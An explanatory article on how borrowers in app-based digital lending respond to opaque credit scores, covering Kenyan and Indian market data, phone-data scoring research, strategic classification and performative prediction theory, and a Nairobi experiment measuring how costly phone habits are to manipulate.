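# How borrowers respond to opaque credit scores in app lending

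## How app lenders score borrowers, and why borrowers respond

Digital credit is lending by phone. People apply for, receive and repay small, short-term loans through an app or a mobile money account, usually without meeting a loan officer. A mobile money account is a wallet that a phone company runs and that works on basic handsets. *The Impact of Digital Credit in Developing Economies*, a research review by Robinson, Park and Blumenstock (2022), describes digital credit as "instant, automated and remote". The phone company Safaricom and the Commercial Bank of Africa launched the first such product, M-Shwari, in Kenya in 2012.

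Many app borrowers have little or no bank history, so lenders predict who will repay from facts about each applicant's phone use, payments and earlier loans. In machine learning, each such fact, such as the number of calls a person made in a week, is called a *feature*. A *decision rule*, a formula fitted to past loans, uses the features to determine whether the lender will lend and usually to set a *loan limit*, the most it will currently lend that person. Lenders rarely publish these rules, which makes them *opaque* to applicants. But borrowers see the result every time they borrow, and some change their behavior in the hope of a better one. Those changes can make the lender's predictions less accurate and leave people with debts they would not otherwise have taken on.

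### The market in 2026

Kenya's central bank has taken licensing applications from digital lenders since March 2022, after public complaints about high costs, abusive debt collection and misuse of personal data. Its July press release, *Licensing of Digital Credit Providers* (2026), lists 252 licensed lenders, with 8.37 million loans worth 150.56 billion shillings as of May. According to Capital FM's *CBK licenses 29 more digital lenders, taking total to 281* (2026), there were 281 licensed lenders by October, and loans had reached 9.6 million, worth 165.1 billion shillings, as of August.

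Kevin Mutiso, who chairs the lenders' association, used the May figure in an opinion piece, allAfrica's *AI Already Decides Who Gets a Loan in Kenya* (2026): "No credit officer read 8.37 million applications. Models did." Mutiso is probably right that models made the decisions, but his count is probably too low. The 8.37 million looks like the number of loans open at one moment, although the central bank describes them as loans that lenders "had granted", which sounds like a running total since licensing. The central bank's shilling totals track the outstanding book. The Rio Times' *Kenya Digital Loan Book Doubles in a Year* (2026) puts outstanding digital loans at 153.8 billion shillings (about $1.18 billion) in June, which is between the May and August totals. Many app loans last between three weeks and three months, so the number of automated decisions in a year would be several times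 larger than 8.37 million.

The growth has come mostly from more accounts. Lenders had 6.74 million active loan accounts in December 2025, up from 3.9 million a year earlier, according to Capital FM's *CBK: Digital loans nearly double to Sh110.1bn in 2025* (2026). The average loan was about 16,300 shillings an account, or roughly $125. All of these counts exclude banks, which are large lenders. KCB Group alone paid out 544 billion shillings in mobile loans across the region during 2025, according to Pulse Kenya's *New scoring models push KCB mobile loans to Sh1.5B per day*, though this is a year's flow of short loans and not directly comparable with an outstanding balance. The Kenyan state also lends by phone through its Hustler Fund, which a minister credited with 28 million borrowers in Capital FM's *Hustler Fund disbursements hit Sh90bn as repeat borrowing, savings rise* (2026).

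The consultancy Redseer put digital lending in India at about 2.2 trillion rupees in the financial year to March 2026, according to IANS's *India's digital lending market grows 13-fold in 5 years* (2026). Nearly 69% of Indian digital borrowers had taken more than one digital loan. This matters because someone who borrows every month has much more use for knowledge of the score than someone who borrows once.

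### One loan, from consent to credit bureau

A hypothetical woman who sells vegetables in Nairobi wants to borrow 1,000 shillings to buy stock. The steps and terms in this example are those of real lenders.

A borrower installs a lending app, which asks for permission to read data on her phone. She agrees, probably without reading the terms. In *Making Digital Credit Truly Responsible* (2019), a study of the Kenyan market by the consultancy MicroSave, borrowers said they rarely paid attention to the terms. The study also found that some lenders took data from customers' phones without informed consent.

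MicroSave sorts the data that lenders score into six types: mobile money records, which show what comes into and goes out of the wallet; whatever the app can scrape from the handset; online activity and social media; credit history with the lender; any traditional financial history; and other personal information. Few lenders say which of these they use or how much each one counts. Ivan Mbowa, then head of the lender Tala in Kenya, gave a partial account in Business Today's *How Tala Uses Your Phone Details to Qualify You for Loans*, from about 2019. Tala looked at the phone, the customer's behaviour inside the app and past repayment. New customers had no past repayment, so the first decision rested largely on their phones, including how they listed their contacts. Mbowa spoke of "over 10,000 factors".

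Our trader's 1,000 shillings, Tala's minimum loan at the time, reach her mobile money account almost at once. She owes the money back within weeks, with a fee. Robinson and colleagues list Tala's fee at 5–15% of the loan and M-Shwari's at 7.5% for 30 days, which is well over 100% a year. When she repays from her phone, the lender gains a record of her repaying a loan, which is much better information than her contact list, and it revises her limit.

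If a borrower does not pay on M-Shwari, the loan rolls over for another 30 days and she owes another 7.5%. After 120 days the lender reports her to a credit bureau, a company that keeps files on borrowers for other lenders to consult. MicroSave analysed Kenyan loan records from 2016 to 2018 and found that about half of the borrowers with a digital loan more than 90 days overdue owed less than $10. To clear her name, a borrower had to apply to the bureau in person and pay about $22. Mutiso recalls that millions of Kenyans ended up on these lists, many for debts of less than 500 shillings, before mass delistings and caps on what lenders could report.

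### How a model learns from past loans

The lender starts with people who have already borrowed. For each of them it has the features as they stood on the day of the loan, and it knows whether the person repaid. A common method, logistic regression, then looks for a set of weights *b* that fits those outcomes:

probability of repayment = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ))

Here the *x*'s are the features. A computer tries values of *b* until the formula gives high probabilities to the people who repaid and low ones to those who did not. A positive weight on a feature means that, among past borrowers, more of it went with better repayment, holding the other features fixed. The lender then puts a new applicant's features into the formula and compares the result with a cutoff. Other methods can capture more complicated patterns. A random forest, for example, averages the votes of several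 hundred decision trees, each grown on a different sample of the past loans. All of these methods rely on correlations, so the lender doesn't need to know why a feature goes with repayment.

In *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment* (2017, published in the World Bank Economic Review in 2020), Björkegren and Grissen built features from raw phone records, which listed the time, length, phone tower and a code for the other party for each call or text. They counted these events by category (calls in each hour of the day, minutes with each contact) and then summarised the counts by their average, spread, trend and regularity. This produced about 5,500 features. They kept to features with some intuitive link to repayment. For example, phone use that repeats on a monthly cycle might suggest a salary, and steady use might suggest someone who manages a balance carefully.

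A lender never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, which Björkegren and Grissen describe as the "missing labels" problem. It can get around this by making a small first loan to a stranger, risking only 1,000 shillings to observe one more outcome. When the lender later refits the model on the enlarged data (*retraining*), the new weights depend partly on which borrowers were approved using the old ones.

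### How well phone and web data predict repayment

Björkegren and Grissen had an unusually clean test. A phone company in a middle-income South American country wanted to move prepaid customers onto monthly bills, which amounts to lending them about $30 a month. It deliberately set a low bar for whom it invited, which avoids most of the missing-labels problem. In *On the Rise of FinTechs* (2018, published in the Review of Financial Studies in 2020), Berg, Burg and colleagues studied a German online furniture shop that sent goods first and asked for payment within 14 days. They used ten features that any website can collect, such as the type of device, the time of day, the email provider and whether the customer mistyped the email address.

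Both teams report accuracy as AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen borrower who repaid as safer than a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.

| | Björkegren and Grissen | Berg and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sample | 7,068 phone subscribers | 270,399 purchases |
| Share who defaulted | 11% (15 days overdue) | about 1% (sent to debt collectors) |
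| AUC, credit bureau data | 0.51–0.57 | 0.683 |
| AUC, phone or web data | 0.61–0.76 | 0.696 |
| AUC, both together | slightly above phone data alone | 0.736 |
| AUC, people with no bureau record | 0.63–0.77 | 0.722 |

Berg and colleagues found that ten pieces of web data predicted default about as well as a German credit bureau's score, and that the two together did better than either alone. Individual features were quite strong predictors. Customers who mistyped their email address defaulted 5.09% of the time, and those who ordered between midnight and six in the morning defaulted 1.97% of the time, against an average of 0.94%. The results for people with no bureau record matter most for digital credit, because banks cannot score them. The model's AUC for this group drops to 0.688 when it is tested on customers it was not fitted to, which is still about as good as for everyone else.

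These models are useful but still make many errors. If the South American company had accepted only the safer half of applicants with credit files, 9.7% of those accepted would have defaulted if chosen by bureau score, and 8.3% if chosen by phone records. The sample also leaned towards heavier phone users, and Grissen worked for the credit-scoring firm that arranged the project.

The models' accuracy also fell over time. When Björkegren and Grissen fitted them on customers who switched early and tested them on those who switched later, the AUC fell from 0.71 to 0.63 for the random forest and from 0.76 to 0.60 for the logistic regression. Some of the patterns the models had learned were specific to certain weeks. Versions that compared people only with others who got credit in the same week started with lower AUCs but changed less, one going from 0.62 to 0.64 and the other from 0.63 to 0.59.

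Borrowers can hardly have caused that decline. Every call and text in the data came before the customer switched plans, and nobody had told these customers that their calls would count towards credit. Berg and colleagues also note that people usually leave web traces without thinking about it. So both studies measure how well such data predict repayment when people are not trying to influence the prediction. A lender that has used its rule for years, on customers who talk to each other, cannot assume that its borrowers aren't trying to do so.

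Björkegren and Grissen warn that some of their indicators are "gameable" by a subscriber who knows the algorithm, and they suggest choosing features and models that make this harder. Berg and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that a statistical pattern can break down once policy relies on it, because people adjust. They point out that some of their features are expensive to fake, such as owning the newest phone, and that others would require people to change their habits. But a few take almost no effort to change. Customers who typed their name and address entirely in lower case defaulted more than twice as often as those who used capitals, and anyone who learned this could start using capitals.

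### Manipulation and improvement

Pressing the shift key would be *manipulation* (also called gaming), which means changing a feature to get a better decision without becoming more likely to repay. In digital credit, a borrower who thinks the lender rewards a busy mobile money account might send 2,000 shillings to a cousin and have the cousin send it back, several times a week. This makes the account look busier without making the borrower any richer, though the transfers do take some fees and effort. Formal models of the problem center on the *manipulation cost*, the money and effort a person needs to change a feature by one unit.

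*Improvement* is a change in behaviour that raises the score and also makes repayment more likely. If the vegetable seller puts aside 50 shillings a day to repay her loan when it falls due, she builds a better record and becomes a safer customer. A lender should want as much of this as possible.

The same feature can often change whether or not the borrower has become a better credit risk, and the lender's data may not show the difference. MicroSave found that Kenyan borrowers tried to raise their limits by saving regularly, borrowing often and repaying early. Repaying early from the week's takings is a real improvement, but repaying early with a loan from a second app creates the same entry in the first lender's records and leaves the borrower owing just as much as before, plus another fee. Frequent borrowing is even harder to interpret, because a loan taken out only to build a record also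 adds a repayment to the file, while costing the borrower 7.5% for money they didn't need.

### Why the limit makes the score worth studying

Digital borrowers face a credit score every few weeks, more often than ordinary loan applicants, and have more at stake as their limits rise. When Mbowa described Tala's terms, loans ranged from 1,000 to 30,000 shillings, so a customer who started at the minimum could in principle work up to a loan thirty times as large. MicroSave found that 62% of the digital borrowers it studied had more than one loan, and suggests that limits too low to meet people's needs are one reason.

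This ladder also helps lenders enforce repayment. Lenders don't sue over $10, and the customer has pledged nothing they could seize, so their remaining option is to stop lending. Robinson and colleagues describe products in Myanmar, Nigeria and Ghana that charge no late fee, where the penalty for default is the loss of future loans. This threat works only if customers believe that their limit depends on their behavior, so a lender that relies on it has to teach them that it does, while keeping the formula secret. Redseer's advice to Indian lenders in 2026 included raising pre-approved limits for borrowers whose credit needs are growing, which would give those borrowers more reason to pay attention to their limits.

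A score can also reflect behaviour that the borrower may not connect with the loan. KCB told shareholders that repayment data from the Hustler Fund had improved its credit scoring (The Star, 2026), so how someone repays a small state loan can affect what a commercial bank will lend them.

Borrowers get little help in working this out. MicroSave found that lenders disclosed little or nothing about how they used, stored or shared personal data, and that several buried important terms in long contracts. Mutiso wants Kenyan rules that would give every borrower clear reasons for an automated refusal, which suggests that many do not get them now. In the Malawian study that Robinson and colleagues review, only a third of potential borrowers knew the interest rate or the due date, or knew that late fees existed, and the lender changed its terms without telling customers. Borrowers can see only their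 limit and what they did before it changed.

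## What theory predicts when borrowers know they are scored

The theory of how people respond to scores mostly starts from a simpler case than app lending, in which borrowers know the formula exactly and choose their best response to it. This keeps the mathematics manageable and gives a benchmark for how much borrowers could distort a score if nothing were hidden from them. The amount of distortion depends mostly on how much the effort or money needed to manipulate the score varies from one borrower to another.

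### A lender that moves first

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes the problem as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and a Contestant who knows the rule can pay to change their features before the Jury applies it. In the paper's example, a school admits pupils by the number of books in their home, because children with more books at home tend to do better at school. Parents respond by filling the attic with unread books.

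Acceptance is worth 1 in this model and rejection −1, so a Contestant will give up as much as 2 to turn a rejection into an acceptance. The Jury can plan for this. Suppose a lender wants to accept everyone who naturally makes at least 50 mobile money transfers a month, and a refused applicant would make up to 20 extra transfers to get in. If the lender sets the bar at 50, anyone who naturally makes at least 30 will get in. If it sets the bar at 70, only the people it wants will get in, but those who naturally make fewer than 70 will have to send transfers they don't need in order to qualify.

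Hardt and colleagues found efficient algorithms for "separable" costs, where the cost of a state, such as owning 100 books, doesn't depend on how the person got there. For costs in general, they proved that even coming close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method handles large cases in reasonable time. Their approach also beat a standard classifier on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, even when spammers gamed only a little.

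Loan limits are different because a better score brings more money, with no single bar to clear. Economists usually model this with a linear rule. The lender offers a + w·x to someone whose feature is x, where w is the weight on the feature and a is a constant. A borrower whose natural level is x can display x′ instead, at a cost of (c/2)(x′ − x)², where c is the manipulation cost. Each extra unit earns the borrower w, and the next unit costs c(x′ − x), so the borrower stops when the two are equal:

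x′ = x + w/c

The size of the shift doesn't depend on the natural level x, so a safe borrower and a risky one with the same c both move by w/c. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, applied a many-feature version of this model to digital credit and tested it in Kenya.

### Equal costs and unequal costs

Suppose that x is the borrower's true creditworthiness, which is what the lender wants to predict, and that c = 1 for everyone. The lender sets w = 1, and every borrower's feature rises by 1. The lender sees the average rise by 1, sets a = −1, and again predicts everyone perfectly. Each borrower has spent half a unit of effort on manipulation that only moved the average. Nobody can safely stop, because the lender would then underestimate their creditworthiness by 1.

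Now suppose that half of the borrowers have c = 1 and the other half cannot shift the feature, perhaps because they have nobody to swap transfers with. Creditworthiness has mean 0 and variance 1 and is unrelated to who can shift. The lender can't tell whether a borrower who displays a 2 is a true 2 who did nothing or a true 1 who moved up. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) call the ability to shift "gaming ability" and show that when incentives are stronger, people's behavior reveals more about their gaming ability and less about how they would naturally behave.

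The lender's error for any one borrower is a + (w − 1)x + w²/c, where the last term is zero for those who cannot shift. If the lender sets a so that errors average out to zero, the mean squared error is

(1 − w)² + V·w⁴

where V is the variance of 1/c across borrowers, here 1/4. The first term is the price of giving the feature too little weight, and the second is the damage from manipulation.

A lender that trains its rule on unmanipulated data gets w = 1 and a = 0, which fits that data perfectly. Once the rule is in use, half of the borrowers look one unit better than they are, and the mean squared error is 0.50. Resetting a to −1/2 cuts the error to 0.25, but the lender then gives the borrowers who shift half a unit too much credit and everyone else half a unit too little. Those who shift put in half a unit of effort to gain that half unit of credit, so they end up no better off than if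 nobody could manipulate, and the others are worse off.

### Retraining, and a rule that anticipates the response

The usual remedy is to retrain on the new data. When borrowers respond to a weight w, regressing creditworthiness on the displayed feature gives a new weight of 1/(1 + w²/4). From a starting weight of 1, successive rounds of retraining give 0.80, 0.862, 0.843 and 0.849, and the weight settles at about 0.848.

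A lender could instead use a *strategy-robust rule*, choosing w to minimise the error formula while taking the borrowers' response into account. Setting the formula's derivative to zero gives w³ = 2(1 − w), so w is about 0.771.

| Rule in the worked example | Weight w | Mean squared error once borrowers respond |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore the feature | 0 | 1.00 |
| Trained on untouched data | 1 | 0.50 |
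| Same weight, constant reset | 1 | 0.25 |
| Retrained until it stops changing | 0.848 | 0.152 |
| Chosen to anticipate the response | 0.771 | 0.141 |

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, proved that the best linear rule always puts less weight on a manipulable feature than the rule that retraining converges to. The retrained rule already fits its own data as well as possible, so lowering the weight slightly barely worsens the fit. It also reduces manipulation, which makes the data more informative, and this gain outweighs the loss of fit.

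The lower weight is hard to stick to. A regression on data from borrowers facing w = 0.771 gives a weight of 0.871 and a predicted error of 0.129. If the lender adopts that weight, borrowers respond to it and the error rises to 0.160. Frankel and Kartik also note that a competitive market would be expected to settle on the retrained rule, because any one bank that deliberately underuses its information puts itself at a disadvantage. Kenya has many licensed lenders, so this probably applies there to features that many of them can see, such as mobile money records. A lender has more control over how it weights behaviour inside its own app.

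Anticipating the response reduces the error by only about 8% in this example, but the gain can be larger under other assumptions. If the borrowers who can shift are on average one standard deviation less creditworthy than those who cannot, with everything else unchanged, retraining settles at w = 1 with an error of 0.25, while the best rule has w = 0.819 and an error of 0.206. In an extreme case that Frankel and Kartik describe, where gaming ability and creditworthiness have an almost perfect negative correlation, the retrained rule can be nearly as bad as ignoring the feature, while the best rule is nearly perfect. The theory doesn't settle whether gaming ability and creditworthiness are positively or negatively correlated among app borrowers, because desperate people have more reason to game a score but better-off people have more means to do it.

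These problems get worse when borrowers have more at stake. If the loan limit matters twice as much to them, they shift twice as far, and in the worked example the error after retraining rises from 0.152 to 0.318, compared with 0.289 under the best rule. This is a problem for lenders that use rising limits to enforce repayment, because the same limits make manipulation worthwhile.

*Muddled Information* also describes a cost of sharing data. Showing people's actions to more observers can make those actions less informative to the observers who could already see them. For example, if borrowers learn that KCB looks at how they repay the Hustler Fund, some will repay it to impress the bank, and the Fund may learn less from its own repayment records.

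### Scores built from several features

*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) extended the analysis to many features. In the model, borrowers distort each feature by an amount equal to its weight in the score times their ability to distort it. No information is lost if the combined effect of these distortions on the decision is the same for every borrower. Otherwise, the best score underweights some features to discourage distortion and overweights others so that it is still right on average. The most heavily underweighted features are those that some borrowers can distort much more easily than others, and those that would be most informative if nobody distorted them.

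Suppose a score uses two equally informative features, but people's ability to distort the first varies twice as much as their ability to distort the second. A lender that saw both features before deciding how to respond would already give more weight to the second. Ball shows that the best score shifts even more weight to it.

In Ball's model, an intermediary such as a credit bureau produces the score, and the lender benefits from seeing only that score. If the lender could see every feature, it would be tempted to go back to the weights that fit the latest data best, as in the example above, and borrowers would expect this. It cannot do so with the score alone because it cannot separate the features again. A lender that can commit to its own rule does better still.

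### Stable rules and optimal rules

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general framework for retraining. It calls a prediction *performative* if using it changes the thing it predicts. Here θ stands for all the numbers in a decision rule (in our case a and w), and D(θ) for the data that come in once the lender uses that rule. A rule is *performatively stable* if no other rule fits its data better, so that retraining on D(θ) returns θ. A rule is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest error when each rule is tested on the data it would itself produce. In the worked example, the stable weight is 0.848 and the optimal weight is 0.771.

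The framework also covers predictions that change the outcome itself. A bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. Perdomo and colleagues model this with a biased coin. A feature equal to +1 or −1 moves the chance of an outcome away from one half by μ, and the prediction moves it further in the same direction, by ε times the rule's weight. The stable weight is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal weight is μ/(1 − 2ε), which are 0.222 and 0.25 if μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1. The optimal rule is steeper than the stable one, the reverse of the gaming example, because extreme predictions make outcomes more extreme and therefore easier to predict. A lender that cared only about accuracy would have a reason to exaggerate the differences between its customers, because its predictions would make those differences larger.

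Perdomo and colleagues also worked out when retraining settles down. The condition involves three quantities:

- ε, the *sensitivity*, is the most that the data can move when the rule changes by one unit.
- β, the *smoothness*, limits how quickly the slope of the loss (the penalty for wrong predictions) can change as the data or the rule change.
- γ, the *strong convexity*, is the least curvature that the loss has. More curvature means a more sharply defined best rule.

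If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable rule. When the rule changes by one unit, the data move by at most ε. This changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ, and the loss's curvature limits the resulting shift in the best-fitting rule to εβ/γ. Because that ratio is below 1, each round brings the rule closer to the stable one. In the worked example, the remaining gap shrinks to about 30% of its size each round. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, still gives the theorem in this form and notes that convergence is not guaranteed if any of its assumptions fails.

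In the worked example, retraining never settles if shifting becomes easy enough that c falls below 0.25 for the borrowers who can shift. At c = 0.2, the weight ends up alternating between 0.8 and 0.2. While the weight is low, borrowers have little reason to manipulate, so the data look clean and the lender raises the weight. Borrowers then manipulate heavily, the data become nearly useless, and the lender lowers the weight again. The error is 0.65 in the low-weight rounds and 2.60 in the high-weight rounds, even if the lender corrects the average each time. Ignoring the feature would give an error of 1.00. A stable rule exists at a weight of 0.446, with an error of 0.554, but retraining moves away from it.

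Perdomo and colleagues simulated retraining with a real credit dataset, letting applicants change features such as their number of open credit lines. Changing a feature is equally hard for every applicant in the simulation, so they all shift by the same amount. The simulation therefore tests whether retraining can keep up as applicants change their features, but it has little bearing on how much information is lost when some applicants can change them more easily than others.

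Retraining can converge to a bad rule. Perdomo and colleagues showed that the distance between stable and optimal rules is bounded, but the bound grows with the sensitivity and with how steeply the loss changes as the data change, so it can be large. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example, with ε between γ/(2β) and γ/β, in which retraining converges to the only stable rule, which is also the worst rule available. A lender whose model stops changing can therefore conclude only that the model fits the data that result from using it.

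Two results cover the cases where the condition fails. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) reports a proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that finding a stable rule in those cases is PPAD-hard, even though one is certain to exist as long as the sensitivity is finite. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding it. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) returns to the game between Jury and Contestant, where finding the best rule overall is also computationally intractable.

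The other result, by Farina and Perdomo, is more encouraging. A "no-regret" learning procedure is one whose average error over time approaches that of the best single rule in hindsight. If a lender updates its model with such a procedure, keeps all the versions and picks one at random for each applicant, the mixture is approximately stable, however the data change in response to the model. The mixture is not guaranteed to be accurate, though, and the random choice would give identical borrowers different limits for no reason they could discover.

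### What if people don't respond perfectly?

*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) criticises the assumption that people know the rule and respond to it perfectly. If they did, and the rule had a hard cutoff, people would either move exactly to the cutoff or stay where they were, so scores would pile up at the cutoff and leave a gap just below it. Jagadeesan and colleagues found neither in American FICO credit scores from 2003, when 620 was a common cutoff for prime loans. The distribution was smooth. As they acknowledge, this evidence is not decisive, because lenders used different cutoffs and considered other information too. They also cite the Kenyan experiment, in which responses were noisy even when participants could see the formula.

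With a hard cutoff, theory predicts that a stable cutoff exists if every borrower responds perfectly, but not if any fraction of borrowers, however small, never respond. In that case, retraining swings the cutoff back and forth between two values. When the cutoff is higher than would be right if no one had responded to scoring, the strategic borrowers who can reach it have all moved up to it, so the only people just below it are those who never respond. The lender can always do better on them by lowering the cutoff, and once it does, the strategic borrowers adjust again.

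The worked example doesn't have this problem, even though half of its borrowers never respond, because a graded limit rewards every extra unit and gives nobody a reason to stop at a particular point. This suggests that digital lenders should expect more instability in the yes-or-no decision to make a first loan than in the size of later limits. Limits that rise in large steps would behave more like cutoffs.

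Jagadeesan and colleagues also find that a lender that assumes perfect responses sets a higher bar than it would under any other model in a broad class, all of which assume that people never spend more on manipulation than acceptance is worth to them. This also maximises the "social burden", which is the average effort and expense that creditworthy people need to be accepted. The customers in the earlier example who had to send pointless transfers bore this burden. If real borrowers respond less precisely than the model assumes, the extra burden is unnecessary.

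In their alternative, called noisy response, each person responds to a slightly wrong version of the rule. This smooths out the pile-up, guarantees a cutoff that is at least locally stable, and leads to a lower cutoff. With a graded limit, though, noise also does harm. If the borrowers who can shift in the worked example each misjudge the weight by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the best weight falls from 0.771 to 0.722 and the error rises from 0.141 to 0.210. This happens because confused borrowers shift by different amounts for reasons unrelated to their creditworthiness. Theory therefore does not predict that borrowers who misunderstand a score damage it less than borrowers who understand it.

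### When scoring makes borrowers safer

The models so far assume that changing a feature never makes anyone more likely to repay. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, asked when a rule can get people to put effort into real improvement. Their main example is a teacher who sees only test and homework scores. Students can raise the test score by cheating, the homework score by looking up answers, or both by studying.

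The same structure applies to a vegetable seller with a few spare hours a month and a lender that scores her wallet balance and her punctuality. An hour spent sending money out and back raises her balance score by 1. An hour spent arranging a second app loan to repay the first raises her punctuality score by 1. An hour of bookkeeping, which leaves her with real savings, raises both scores by 0.6. If the lender counts only the balance, circular transfers earn 1 point an hour and bookkeeping earns 0.6. If it weights the two scores equally, bookkeeping earns 1.2, and it remains the best use of her time as long as neither weight is more than 1.5 times the other.

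Now suppose that bookkeeping raises each score by only 0.4. She can raise each by 0.5 by splitting the hour between the two tricks, so she won't keep books however the scores are weighted. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, in general, a rule can induce the effort an evaluator wants if and only if people cannot get better features by switching that effort to other activities. If some reasonable rule can induce that effort, a simple linear one can too.

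The lender must know which activities count as improvement, and it can't learn this from a model fitted to past loans. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) defines improvement as the average outcome after people respond to a rule minus the average outcome before. The rule encourages improvement if the difference is positive and gaming otherwise. An outcome can change only if people change something that causes it. If a monthly cycle in phone use is a sign of a salary, as Björkegren and Grissen suggested, a borrower who starts making more calls at the end of every month will look salaried in the data without having a salary.

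Avoiding features that don't cause repayment isn't enough to solve the problem, and it isn't always necessary. Miller and colleagues give an example in which a rule uses only a consequence of the outcome but still produces improvement, because changing the consequence together with its cause is easier than changing it alone. A wallet balance may work this way if saving is the easiest way to keep a high balance, which lenders would have to check. Miller and colleagues also proved that designing rules that reliably encourage improvement is at least as hard as working out which variables cause which. A lender would therefore probably have to experiment with what it rewards and see whether repayment changes, as well as collect more loan records.

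Frankel and Kartik (2020), in slides for *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, point out that if changing a feature does make people safer borrowers, the lender should give that feature more weight than the worked example recommends. They add that a designer who wants to spare people the burden of manipulation should give it less. The lender therefore needs to know how much of borrowers' response is real improvement before it can tell whether to raise or lower the weight.

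In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), people can do nothing, manipulate with little effort and an uncertain result, or improve with more effort and a certain result. Those close to the cutoff choose to manipulate, which suggests that the borrowers most tempted to game a digital credit score are those just short of a first loan or the next large increase in their limit. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends Kleinberg and Raghavan's question to accept-or-refuse decisions and to people who may not fully understand the rule or which features affect which others. This is much closer to the situation of app borrowers, who have to guess at both.

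## A controlled experiment: the Smart Sensing app in Nairobi

In theory, a lender can predict better by anticipating how borrowers will respond to its decision rule, but it needs to know how hard each feature is to change. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, measured this for 64 phone habits in an experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. They then trained a "strategy-robust" rule that anticipates these responses and compared it with a standard rule, both with the formula visible to participants and with it hidden. They knew of no earlier work that had put such a rule into use and tested it against real manipulation. EconPapers lists the paper in the ninth 2026 issue of the *American Economic Review*.

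### Paying people for how they used their phones

Financial regulations stopped the researchers from making loans, so they imitated a lending app and paid rewards instead. The Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, recruited the participants and helped them install an app called Smart Sensing. It ran in the background and logged calls, texts, app use, battery levels, wifi connections and location. The researchers turned these logs into more than 1,000 features for each person each week.

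Every Wednesday at noon the app offered each participant a "challenge" that ran until the following Tuesday. Busara paid the winnings by mobile money a day later. For the first 19 weeks, some participants got a flat fee and had nothing to do, which showed how they normally used their phones. Others got a reward tied to one habit, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call, up to 250 shillings. The researchers set the rates at random and made a few negative, so that comparing people on different rates would show how much people change each habit for money.

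The last eight weeks, from November 2019 to January 2020, came closer to credit scoring. The app might offer a participant up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it guessed that she was a high earner. Other targets included marital status, technical skills and an above-median score on Raven's matrices, a non-verbal intelligence test. The app guessed using a linear rule with at most three features, and the payment rose smoothly with the predicted value.

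The experiment randomly assigned each participant a standard or a strategy-robust rule, which was either opaque or transparent. Participants with an opaque rule saw only the target and the maximum reward, while those with a transparent rule also saw the formula in plain words and a calculator with sliders. One formula paid 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent or received in the evening, plus 5 for every 10 calls made. Nobody who had seen the formula for a target later received an opaque rule for that target.

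### What it costs to change a habit

The researchers used the linear response described earlier, in which a person paid w per unit shifts a habit by w/c, where c is the manipulation cost. Their estimates of c show how much a reward of one US cent (about one shilling at the time) per unit would shift a habit over a week.

| Habit | Estimated cost c | Expected change per week at 1 cent a unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
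| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 more |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 more |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2 more |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 1 more |
| Different people who text you | 6.04 | 0.2 more |
| Average call length, in seconds | 3.1 million | none |

Texting is much easier to change than calling, probably because texts cost so little to send. Björkegren and colleagues also conclude that outgoing contact is easier to change than incoming contact. This is clearly true of calls, but the estimates for texts sent and received are almost the same, perhaps because a text often gets a reply. When the app paid for missed incoming calls, participants sent more texts, possibly to ask their contacts to call them.

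The highest cost estimates, which run into the millions, mostly mean that the experiment detected no change, because the estimation method includes a penalty that pushes costs upward where the data show little response. Even the response for texts is imprecise. A simple regression puts it at 25 extra texts for each cent of reward, with a standard error of 16. The researchers can still firmly reject the hypothesis that people ignored the rewards altogether.

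People differed greatly in how easily they could change their habits. Those who said they had advanced technical skills found it only 9% easier, but once the researchers allowed for differences they couldn't explain, the person at the 90th percentile found manipulation twice as easy as the person at the 10th. People also differed most on the habits that were easiest to change on average. In Frankel and Kartik's model, a lender loses information because of such differences.

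Two of the model's assumptions held up fairly well. Behavior changed roughly in proportion to the size of the reward, although people responded less to penalties than to payments. Paying for one habit usually had no detectable effect on the others. The researchers therefore set all these effects to zero, including the few they detected.

### Training a rule that allows for the response

The strategy-robust rule takes four steps to estimate:

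1. Average each person's habits over the weeks without rewards, to get their natural level x of each habit.
2. Compare the rewarded weeks with those natural levels, and find the costs c that best explain why people on higher rates shifted further.
3. Estimate how much people vary in their ability to manipulate, γ, so that a person's shift becomes γw/c. Part of γ depends on technical skills. The rest is a random term, whose distribution comes from how far people over- or undershot the predicted shift.
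4. Choose the constant a and the weights w that minimise the average squared error *after* everyone has shifted.

The last step minimises the average, over people and over random draws of γ, of

(y − a − Σ wₖ(xₖ + γwₖ/cₖ))² + λ Σ |wₖ|

Here y is the correct payment given the person's true characteristic. The final term is the usual LASSO penalty, which grows with the size of the weights and so removes weak features from the rule. The researchers set λ to leave at most three features, partly so that the formula would fit on a cheap phone's screen. Their standard rule is an ordinary LASSO, the same formula without γw/c.

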